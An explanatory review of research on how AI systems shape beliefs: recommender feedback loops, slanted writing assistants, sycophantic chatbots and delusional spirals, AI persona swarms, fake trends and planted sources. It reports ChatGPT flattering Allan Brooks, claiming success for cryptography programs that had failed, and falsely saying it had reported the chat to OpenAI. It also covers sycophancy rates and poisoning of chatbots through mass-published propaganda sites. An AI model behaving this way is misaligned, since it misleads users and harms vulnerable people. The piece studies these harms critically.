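None of these studies has shown a deployed recommender changing its users' preferences in order to get more clicks later. Carroll and colleagues, who published their simulation in 2022, noted that recommenders had traditionally served users' current preferences and that no one had yet measured how much manipulation occurred in practice. They also described training for long-term engagement as a growing trend, with work under way at YouTube and Meta.

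Simulated users may be easier to change than real ones. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, modelled people who know that content influences them and respond by consuming less of it, which can prevent or limit unwanted changes of opinion. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds that opinions may drift back to a baseline after a temporary change. If that happened in the ten-round example, the system would have to keep accepting losses to shift the user's taste, and A might no longer be worthwhile. Both papers also rely on models, so they don't show how easily real people change.

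*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a real platform that found part of the feedback loop. A temporary campaign meant to promote social good changed how users behaved, and the recommender learned from their behaviour. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. But the campaign, not the recommender, started the change in behaviour, so the experiment does not show that a recommender would learn to cause one.

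*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Hale and Summerfield, 2025) provides more direct evidence that an AI system can change what people want. In trials with 3,534 people, the researchers varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. Over four weeks with relationship-seeking versions, people's desire to continue the conversations became detached from how much they enjoyed them, a pattern associated with dependence. They gained no discernible benefit in psychological or social health.

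The researchers set the chatbot's behaviour themselves, so their trials do not show whether training for engagement would produce it. Some companies already train chatbots for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports 15 rounds of improvement to social chatbots with millions of users. Engagement was a central goal, and the paper lists reliable detection of reward hacking as an unsolved problem.

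## Writing assistants that suggest what to say next

A writing assistant supplies material while people are putting a view into words, whereas a feed supplies material they may or may not use later, when they form a view. Researchers can choose the slant of the assistant's suggestions, assign it at random and then ask the writers what they think. This makes these experiments the closest test so far of whether an AI system can steer thoughts that people take to be their own.

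### A hidden instruction

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, the assistant's suggestion began to appear in grey, letter by letter, and the writer could accept it word by word with the tab key.

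The software added a hidden instruction to the writers' text before sending it to the model. For half of the assisted writers, the instruction was to explain why social media is good for society, and for the other half, why it is bad. This was not enough in early trials, because the model followed the opinion of any writer who argued firmly for the other side. The researchers therefore inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86% of the full sentences that the assistant suggested supported the intended side, as did 62% of its endings to sentences that the writer had begun.

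A separate group of 500 people judged the essays sentence by sentence. Unaided writers argued that social media is bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience accounted for some of this effect. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), the assistants shifted essays by 0.38 points when people finished in under 160 seconds, but by only 0.20 when they took four to six minutes.

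People can write things they don't believe, so the researchers also surveyed the writers' opinions afterwards. In that survey, 45% of writers with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one moved it by 0.19 in the other direction. Either shift would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

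The two assistants differed only in their hidden instructions, so the novelty of the tool cannot explain why their users ended up with different opinions. Few participants were probably trying to please the researchers, since only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions when asked what the study was about.

Few writers noticed the slant. Among those who disagreed with the assistant, 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 10% of those who agreed with it. These two groups are approximate because participants reported their earlier opinions only at the end, after the assistant had slightly changed how they remembered them.

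### The same arguments as a list

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. The first tested whether writers' views had shifted simply because they had read some good arguments. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In this experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, and some had an assistant that favoured testing and suggested about 24 words at a time. Others read a list of the assistant's arguments, then wrote without it.

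On a five-point scale, people who used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote unaided. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the assistant did more than supply arguments. But people saw the list before writing instead of during it, so the difference could come from the timing of the arguments, their form, or both.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the work, gave Dolan several possible explanations. People may persuade themselves, either by adjusting their opinion to match what they have written or by inferring their opinion from it. Or the suggested arguments may be foremost in their minds when they take the survey.

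About 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its text, and their opinions shifted toward its position too. These people chose to refuse the suggestions, so they may have differed from the other users from the start. But that difference probably made the shift harder to detect, because Jakesch and colleagues found that writers who disagreed with their assistant accepted less of its text. People who refused everything would therefore be expected to end up further from its position.

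The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, which now ran on the more capable GPT-4, leaned liberal on some of these topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while the opinions of people without it did not change. Roughly three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Telling people about the bias did not reduce its effect.

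The effect extends to topics on which many people already have firm views, such as the death penalty in the United States. How long it lasts is unknown, because both teams measured opinions soon after a single writing session. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their study was probably temporary. Nobody has shown whether daily use of a slanted assistant would strengthen the effect or whether writers would get used to it.

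### From a suggestion to a paragraph

Bhat and colleagues conducted interviews that help to explain how this influence works. They spoke to 19 people right after each had finished writing, and also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions. The logs come from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, so analysing them is not a second, independent test. Bhat and colleagues describe reactive writing as having three steps.

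They call the first one attention capture. A suggestion appears where the writer is already looking, just when the writer has stopped to think. P6, a trained writer, tried to type fast enough to keep the assistant from interrupting. In the logs, assisted writers took an average of 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. If unaided writers had been shown suggestions whenever they paused, the suggestions would have been visible for only 72 seconds, so assisted writers probably spent most of the difference reading and judging them.

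In the second step, agreement-governed inclusion, writers decide whether to keep a suggestion mainly by whether they agree with it, which is a much easier test to meet than whether they would have said it themselves. P7 accepted sentences because they did not contradict anything P7 had planned to say. P1 read every suggestion in full for the first few sentences, then started pressing tab to accept them before reaching the end, partly because the polished prose sounded as if its writer had researched the subject.

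P4 shared the assistant's low opinion of social media, but thought that without the assistant "I probably would've given a different reason" for that opinion. An assistant can therefore change a person's reasons for a view without changing the view. A survey limited to whether social media is good for society would miss this influence.

The third step is personalisation. P7 accepted a line about social media connecting people all over the world, found it generic, and added a personal experience to explain it. P7 also doubted that the benefits of social media outweighed the harms, and so deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" but kept the rest of the claim. In the cryptomnesia experiments, this kind of work led people to remember other people's ideas as their own. When asked whether the assistant had influenced the essay, P7 said no, explaining that some of its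 suggestions had not made it in.

### Whether the suggestion came first

To analyze the logs, Bhat and colleagues had a language model sort the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and keeping in touch with family. If a writer had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the essay mentioned it were 3.97 times as high. For the text that writers typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. If 20% of writers would mention a topic without a suggestion, about 50% would mention it at the first odds ratio and about 29% at the second.

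These numbers don't measure the assistant's influence, because its suggestions depended on what people had already written. Someone who has just typed a sentence about bullying is likely to be offered another one about bullying, and the log will then show a suggestion and an essay on the same topic even though the writer thought of it first. Jakesch and colleagues needed their second hidden instruction for the same reason.

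The popularity of a topic can create the same illusion. Imagine 100 writers and an assistant with no influence at all. Half of the writers mention misinformation, and the assistant happens to suggest it to half of them, so 25 people both see it and write about it. Small businesses are a rarer subject, which ten people mention and ten see suggested, with an overlap of one. Pooling the two topics gives:

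| | Wrote about the topic | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Saw a suggestion on it | 26 | 34 |
| Saw none | 34 | 106 |

The odds of writing about a topic are about 2.4 times as high with a suggestion (26 to 34) as without one (34 to 106), even though nobody in the example was influenced. The formula Bhat and colleagues give for their estimates does not adjust for a topic's popularity or for what the writer had already typed. They describe their work as "not strictly causal".

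However, the experiment assigned the assistant's slant at random, so comparing the groups avoids both problems. Writers with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, and writers with the favourable one devoted more to global connections, friends and family. The groups should have been equally inclined to write about each of these topics before they started, so the assistants did change what people wrote about. However, 3.97 is a poor measure of how much.

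The evidence that suggestions influenced the sentences people typed themselves is weaker. It consists of the 1.65 figure, which has the same weaknesses, and interviews in which people such as P16 said a suggestion had started a train of thought. The later experiment provides better evidence that suggestions affect more than the words writers copy, because some participants accepted no suggested text but changed their opinions anyway.

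### Assistants that nobody told to take a side

All of these assistants had instructions to argue for one side. An ordinary assistant may have leanings, but users can easily override them. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) measured the political stance of GPT 5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, and found that its stance in writing tasks mostly reflected what the user had asked for. Someone who asks for an essay against fracking, for example, will get one. The study also found that requests for writing help produced more polarised text than other requests.

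A similar tendency shows up when people use AI to express their own opinions. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals, such as compulsory vaccination against COVID-19. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph on each proposal, using the person's rating of it on a 100-point scale, their reasons in bullet points, or the paragraph they had written. The models had no instructions to favour a side. The writers could edit the result until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in small ways. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better.

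More than 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing how they were written. On 100-point scales, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic with AI help. They also seemed slightly less angry. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make their position look more extreme. The three models produced similar distortions, which were smaller when a model was asked only to improve or rewrite a finished paragraph.

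The writers also came to seem more alike. Those who had seemed unsure when writing in their own words gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who had already seemed confident gained fewer than three.

Röttger and colleagues measured how writers come across, not what they believe. Their baseline was the writer's own paragraph, which may express the writer's opinion poorly. Someone who strongly supports a proposal but writes about it hesitantly will look more extreme in a clearer version, and may rightly feel that version is more accurate. It is also unknown whether people who approve a bolder statement of their view later come to hold the bolder view, although the research on self-persuasion gives some reason to expect it.

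The distortions affect readers. In a further experiment with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. The advantage came from the paragraphs that had most changed how the writer came across, and AI versions that gave much the same impression as the original were no more persuasive.

Companies have little incentive to correct this. When Röttger and colleagues had software pick the AI draft that best preserved the writer's position, the added extremity fell by more than half, but writers preferred the AI version in 49% of cases, down from 59%. The drafts had also lost some of the confidence and clarity that writers had liked.

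Evidence on other kinds of bias is mixed. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), which concerns gender stereotypes, suggests that one earlier study may have found no transfer of bias from assistant to writer because its assistant had no measurable bias. The paper also describes an experiment by Connor Baumler and Hal Daumé III in which stereotypes persisted in people's stories even when the assistant suggested words that contradicted them, so a writer's existing habits can outweigh a suggestion.

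The direction of an ordinary model's influence is also hard to predict. According to *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a model can be liberal on average and still conservative on a particular subject. A user who writes about many subjects might therefore get small pushes in different directions. This would be less alarming than an assistant with a hidden instruction, but harder to detect.

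### Better ideas that are more alike

An assistant with no political slant can still narrow the range of ideas, because many people consult the same one. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that readers judged stories more creative when the writers had received ideas from an AI system, but that these stories resembled one another more than stories written without help. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites several later studies that also found greater similarity among texts or ideas that people produced with AI.

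Whether this happens seems to depend on which part of the work people hand over. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native speakers of English to invent metaphors and explain them. Some worked alone, some got AI suggestions for both the metaphor and the explanation, and some came up with their own metaphor and got AI help only with explaining it. Software converted each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close it was to the average of the other metaphors on the same topic from the same condition. A higher score means the metaphors were more alike.

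| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helped only with the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became clearly more alike when the AI system supplied them. The increase in similarity was larger than the difference between native and non-native speakers who worked alone. When people thought of their own metaphors, these stayed about as varied as they were without AI. But when the comparison included the explanations, the texts of people who had help only with explaining also became more alike, so the assistant seems to have standardised their wording but not their ideas.

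Mor Naaman, who worked on most of the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he similarly turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the original idea is his.

Individual writers have a reason to accept AI suggestions. People who did not know which metaphors came from AI rated metaphors from the suggestion group as more creative. The loss of variety is visible only when someone compares many writers' work.

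Individual writers may not benefit either. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026), 285 students wrote a 1,000-word story alone one day and another with ChatGPT the next. Some could only approve or reject what ChatGPT produced at each stage, some planned the story before ChatGPT drafted it, and some worked with ChatGPT throughout. The first group's stories were the least varied, and their quality fell by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale relative to the stories of students who worked with ChatGPT throughout. However, the first group could not contribute any ideas of their own, and few people use a chatbot that strictly.

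*Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that AI help can increase the variety of people's ideas. Participants who developed product ideas with a language model that asked them questions ended up with more diverse ideas than they started with. Their ideas were also more diverse than those of participants whose model led the work and answered in a single step. In a further study, a model that led the work over several rounds did not make people's ideas more alike.

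## Chatbots that convince people they have made a discovery

Developing an idea with a chatbot over many rounds can improve the idea, but can also convince someone that a vague or worthless idea is a breakthrough. That person then believes the idea is new and their own, and the chatbot has encouraged both beliefs.

These conversations often start with a loose remark from the user, for example that numbers might change over time. The chatbot restates the remark in technical language, calls it original and offers to work out the equations. The user, who could not have written the equations, accepts, and the result looks like a theory. A language model produces each reply by continuing the conversation so far, including its own earlier praise. After a dozen such exchanges, it is continuing a conversation in which it has treated the user's idea as a discovery, so its next reply is likely to do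 the same.

Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, found this pattern in the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They had a language model label 391,562 messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. The most common sign, in 36% of the chatbots' messages, was a summary of what the user had just said. Summarising can be harmless, but these chatbots often also extended the user's thought and told users that they were unique and that their ideas had grand implications. Moore and colleagues explain that many of the 19 came from a support group, so the logs cannot be used to estimate how common such conversations are.

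Restating an idea also affects whose it seems to be. People who improve somebody else's idea are more likely to remember it as their own. A flattering chatbot does much of the improving itself and credits the user with the result, so the user can be wrong about where the idea came from even if they remember the whole conversation.

### Allan Brooks and the numbers that emerge

The best-documented case is that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto. He gave his entire ChatGPT history to Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times, who analysed it in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025).

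On 6 May 2025, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about it. The conversation moved on to physics, and Brooks said that current models of the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thinks this is where ChatGPT's replies turned from mostly accurate to flattering.

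ChatGPT soon described Brooks's vague idea about time and mathematics as revolutionary. Eight hours after his first question, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy" and, because Brooks had not finished high school, listed people without degrees who had transformed their fields, including Leonardo da Vinci. His lack of training was a reason to doubt the theory, but ChatGPT presented it as something he shared with these innovators.

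The theory, which ChatGPT named Chronoarithmics, held that numbers can "emerge" over time. ChatGPT suggested uses for it in logistics, astronomy and cryptography. When Brooks asked for proof, it wrote real programs to attack the encryption that protects payments. The programs made little progress, but ChatGPT reported success, and Brooks lacked the expertise to notice the error. Broken encryption would be an emergency, so ChatGPT told him to warn people and drafted messages for him to send to security specialists and government agencies. Only a mathematician at a US federal agency replied, asking for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious, and that at least one security agency was probably watching him.

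Over three weeks and about 300 hours, Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He asked it more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and it reassured him every time. These answers all came from the same chatbot continuing the same story, so they were not separate opinions. His best friend had come to believe in the theory too, so he was no help in checking it.

Brooks finally described the theory to Gemini, the Google chatbot he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was true close to 0%. He confronted ChatGPT, which admitted after a long exchange that the discovery was not real. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom the reporters consulted, also found the formulas and programs unpersuasive. He said they blurred technical terms with their everyday meanings.

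An informal test suggests that Gemini helped Brooks because he had presented the whole claim at once, without the praise that had accumulated around it in ChatGPT, and not simply because Gemini was a better model. Hill and Freedman gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the ChatGPT conversation and asked each model for the next reply. Wherever they joined the conversation, both models went along with the theory much as ChatGPT had. A new conversation does not always start without that history, because in February 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that carries information from earlier chats into new ones.

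Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the full transcript. According to Futurism, his automated analysis found that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed unwavering agreement, and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that after Brooks stopped believing in the discovery, ChatGPT repeatedly told him it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it had no means of doing. Brooks is now suing OpenAI, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026).

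### How much chatbots flatter

Sycophancy is much more common than delusion. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing harmful acts such as forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The Reddit community had ruled that the writer was in the wrong in all 2,000 posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

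Cheng and colleagues report that, overall, models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was "48% higher". That would be about 87% if the difference is in percentage points, or about 58% if it is relative.

They then tested the effect on users. In one of three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model that either took their side or did not. Those with the flattering model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI system did not reduce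 its effect on their judgement.

Participants often called the flattering models "objective", "fair" or "honest". This could make a chatbot's praise particularly misleading for an amateur scientist, who may discount a friend's praise as kindness but treat the chatbot's as an assessment. However, the experiments dealt with quarrels, not theories. They also compared a model that approved of the user with one that disapproved, so part of the difference may come from the second model's criticism.

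### How many conversations distort beliefs

Sharma and colleagues analyzed Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, which gives some idea of how common serious cases are. They graded each conversation by its potential to distort the user's picture of reality. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, and validating a questionable belief counted as moderate. A conversation was severe if Claude confirmed a delusion, such as the belief that the government was plotting against the user, or gave the user made-up information.

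Severe potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. One user in Brooks's situation might account for dozens of them, so the number of people involved could be lower.

A conversation can also have the potential for harm without causing any. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator because of it. Sharma and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, because people may act on a belief without mentioning it to the chatbot. Most users who showed such signs expressed no regret.

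In the moderate and severe cases, Claude rarely invented claims outright. More often, it validated what the user already believed or gave precise answers to questions nobody could answer precisely. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, so the distortion grew over the conversation. Some came to see themselves as prophets or chosen ones, encouraged by replies such as "CONFIRMED".

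The study has no separate category for false discoveries. Conversations about science and technology had relatively low rates of distortion, but most of these conversations presumably involved ordinary questions. The researchers examined one conversation at a time, so they could miss a belief that developed over several weeks of separate chats.

### Causes and prior vulnerability

Training on users' approval, which can reward flattery, is one likely cause of sycophancy. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that language models are very good at inferring from small clues what kind of conversation a user wants. Someone who writes like a researcher on the verge of a breakthrough will get the replies that the researcher's assistant would give in a film. On this account, the chatbot can mislead people without planning to, and its enthusiasm is weak evidence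 that an idea is good.

The role of the user's own condition is harder to establish. Brooks had no history of mental illness. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks disagreed, saying he had smoked for decades without trouble, and his therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional.

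Larger samples suggest that vulnerability raises the risk. Sharma and colleagues found more potential for distortion in conversations where the user was in distress or crisis. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric case notes that identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Santa Clara University. That would be about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, but many of them may have been ill before they used the app. None of these figures shows how many would have stayed well without a chatbot.

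Milder effects do not seem to require any illness. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery affected how people judged their own conduct across a wide range of personalities and attitudes to AI.

### Whether newer models do better

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed parts of real delusional conversations to newer models. It took 589 stretches of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 users, stopped at each of the user's messages and had the newer model write the next reply. Another language model judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours. The table gives the percentage of replies with delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, and with sycophancy, which includes attributing grand significance to the user's ideas.

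| Source of the replies | Delusional behaviour | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | about 21% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% |

The first row exaggerates the progress, because the researchers had chosen these stretches of conversation for their harmful replies. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet did much better when it answered the same messages again. In the fairer comparison, with GPT-4o's new replies, GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often. On sycophancy, GPT-5.4 only returned to about the level of the older GPT-4 Turbo.

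Adding 100 earlier messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. But when old logs are replayed, the new model continues a conversation that another model helped to shape. This tests whether the new model will interrupt an existing delusion, but not whether it would have encouraged one from the beginning.

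### Telling a real discovery from a false one

AI systems now make real discoveries, including proofs of famous open problems in mathematics. So a chatbot's involvement is no longer a good reason to dismiss a claim, though its praise is still weak evidence that the claim is true.

A chatbot's praise is weak evidence of a discovery if the chatbot praises false claims almost as often as real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one claimed breakthrough in 1,000 is real, and that a chatbot deep in conversation praises 95% of the real ones and 90% of the false ones. Praise then multiplies the odds that a claim is real by only 95/90, or about 1.06, so the chance stays at about 0.1%. Now suppose that 95% of real breakthroughs pass an outside test, but only 1% of false ones do. Passing multiplies the odds by 95 and raises the chance to about 9%, and passing a second, independent test raises it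 to about 90%. If better AI made real breakthroughs ten times as common among such claims, the chance would still be only about 1% after praise, but 49% after one outside test.

A test is external in this sense only if its result cannot come from the chatbot that helped with the idea. Brooks asked for a test, but ChatGPT both ran it and reported the outcome. He could instead have asked a friend to encrypt a message, keep the key and see whether the method recovered the text. In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language. Passing that check is strong evidence that the proof is correct, but someone must still make sure that the formal statement means what the author thinks it means and that nobody has proved it before.

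The LessWrong post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) lists warning signs that a chatbot may have convinced someone of a false discovery. The idea often combines physics, mathematics or consciousness with invented terms and words such as "recursive" or "quantum". The person has usually published nothing in the field, and the chatbot may have told them that their doubts are a sign that the idea is valid.

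The post recommends starting with a strong model that has never seen the idea, with memory and personalisation turned off. It advises users to decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer, and to present the work without saying it is theirs, because models are more inclined to validate a user's own project. Taking the criticism back to the original chatbot is risky, since it may explain the criticism away. Asking a chatbot to be "brutally honest" doesn't help much either because, as *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* points out, a critic that attacks everything is no more informative than one that praises everything.

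Except in pure mathematics, an idea that survives should then be tested with an experiment that could prove it wrong, and the prediction should be made public before the results come in. One commenter objected that plenty of good science begins without a hypothesis or an experiment, and said it is better to ask whether the person knows the current state of the field. Another suggested asking the model for related work, which can show the user that the idea is already well known.

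The last step is to show the work to people who know the subject. Brooks tried this but learned little, because nearly everyone ignored him and ChatGPT gave him a flattering explanation for their silence. Scientists now receive so many claimed breakthroughs that they may ignore a good one too. eggsyntax therefore advises sending them a short, plain statement of the idea, with the data and the tests it has passed.

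## Fake crowds, fake trends and planted sources

Someone who doubts a chatbot's praise can check how many other people hold a view, what they have started to discuss and what other websites report. These checks help little if one party has fabricated the people, the discussion or the websites.

### Apparent consensus

Treating agreement as evidence is often sensible. Suppose that each person who independently reaches a conclusion multiplies the odds that it is right by 1.5, like each fact in the earlier example about social media. Ten people who agree should then move a reader from 50% to about 98%. If the ten are really accounts run by one person with a sincere opinion, they should move the reader only to 60%. If that person would have posted the same thing whatever the truth was, they should not move the reader at all. All three cases look the same on a screen. People also judge what is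 normal to think and acceptable to say by how many others seem to agree, so an apparent majority can influence them without offering any reasons.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that AI could supply such majorities. They describe swarms of AI agents that pose as people, keep the same identities and memories over time, and need little human oversight. The agents pursue a shared aim but vary their wording and adapt to how others respond. Older networks of automated accounts tend to post similar messages on similar schedules, which helps platforms catch them. A swarm could give each account its own slang and habits. It could also raise the same story in communities that usually disagree, making support for it seem to cross political lines.

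Most of this is a forecast. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They distinguish four levels of automation. At the lowest, people use language models to write, translate or vary messages. At the second, people still largely direct sets of invented personas. At the third, agents adjust their messages and targets with less supervision. At the highest, which they consider speculative, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

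There is evidence for the lowest level. One state-backed campaign published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. Researchers have also shown that small models on ordinary hardware can write short political messages in the voices of invented people, but they have not tested such models in a real coordinated campaign. Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed operations to come before autonomous ones. In a mixed operation, AI would draft many versions of a message, and real influencers, activists or journalists would choose one, adapt it and post it under their own names. Checking whether the accounts belonged to real people would not expose such a campaign.

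No one knows whether a swarm would change many minds. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to run a covert campaign on Twitter. About 1% of users received 70% of the exposure, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI could help a similar campaign post more and adapt faster, but lasting changes in public opinion will probably remain hard to achieve at scale, according to *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026).

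A fake crowd might also influence people who never see it. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, but they include many of the journalists, politicians and teachers who influence national debate. If these public figures mistake a fabricated consensus for public opinion, they may repeat it on the radio, where listeners cannot inspect the accounts behind it. Language models perform worse in many African languages, so convincing fake personas are harder to run in those languages, but also harder to detect.

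### Apparent novelty

A list of trending topics is supposed to show what many people have just started to discuss, so a fake trend can mislead users about what is new in the world. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019) found that attackers had fabricated a large share of Twitter's trends in Turkey through astroturfing, which means faking grassroots support.

The attackers controlled a large number of accounts, some fake and others hijacked from real users. Many of these accounts posted the chosen phrase at about the same time, padded with random Turkish words such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". They usually deleted the posts within ten minutes. Twitter refreshed its list every five minutes but did not check whether the posts still existed, so a phrase could start trending after the posts promoting it were all gone. Users who clicked on it then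 saw none of the nonsense, and the attackers could fill the empty page with new posts.

To observe the attacks directly, the researchers set up a bait account and let the attackers take it over. The account posted and deleted 563 tweets in six months. The researchers then searched for the same pattern in an archive of 1% of all tweets and records of deletions. They found 19,485 different phrases that attackers had promoted between June 2015 and September 2019, using more than 108,000 accounts. In at least 90.6% of the cases they could examine closely, the attack had created the trend from scratch.

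In the summer of 2019, phrases that attackers promoted made up an average of 47.5% of the phrases that reached Turkey's top five trending list each day, and 19.7% of those that reached the worldwide top ten. The Turkish figure peaked at 68.4%, four days before Istanbul reran its mayoral election. Attacked phrases typically started trending about five minutes after the posts that promoted them, while other phrases took about an hour.

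A place on the list did not guarantee attention. One attack promoted a café, but only the attackers' accounts mentioned it. Another promoted a slogan for Ekrem İmamoğlu, a candidate in the Istanbul election, and popular users then took it up. A third promoted "Syrians Get Out!", which drew wide attention and caused a controversy. In the last two cases, real interest followed a false signal of public interest. Someone who arrived an hour later would have found a genuine discussion, with no sign of how it began.

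Elmas and colleagues measured what the list displayed and did not test its effect on users' beliefs, although the experiments on agenda setting suggest that such a list could affect which issues people consider important. Their trend data end in 2019. They reported the problem to Twitter twice and saw the attacks continue until at least February 2021, but their study does not show how common fake trends are on X today. The attackers did not need a language model, but with one they could replace the random words with sensible posts. That would remove one of the two clues that gave them away, leaving only the mass deletions.

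### Sources planted for chatbots

A chatbot can pick up a claim from its training data or from a web search it runs to answer a question. "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model) means publishing material in the hope that chatbots will absorb or retrieve it.

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it had about 150 sites, which republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German edition alone has published more than 800,000 in three years, and that about 80% of its sources are on the messaging app Telegram. The sites are awkward to use and attract few visitors, so researchers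 suspect they are meant to be read by software.

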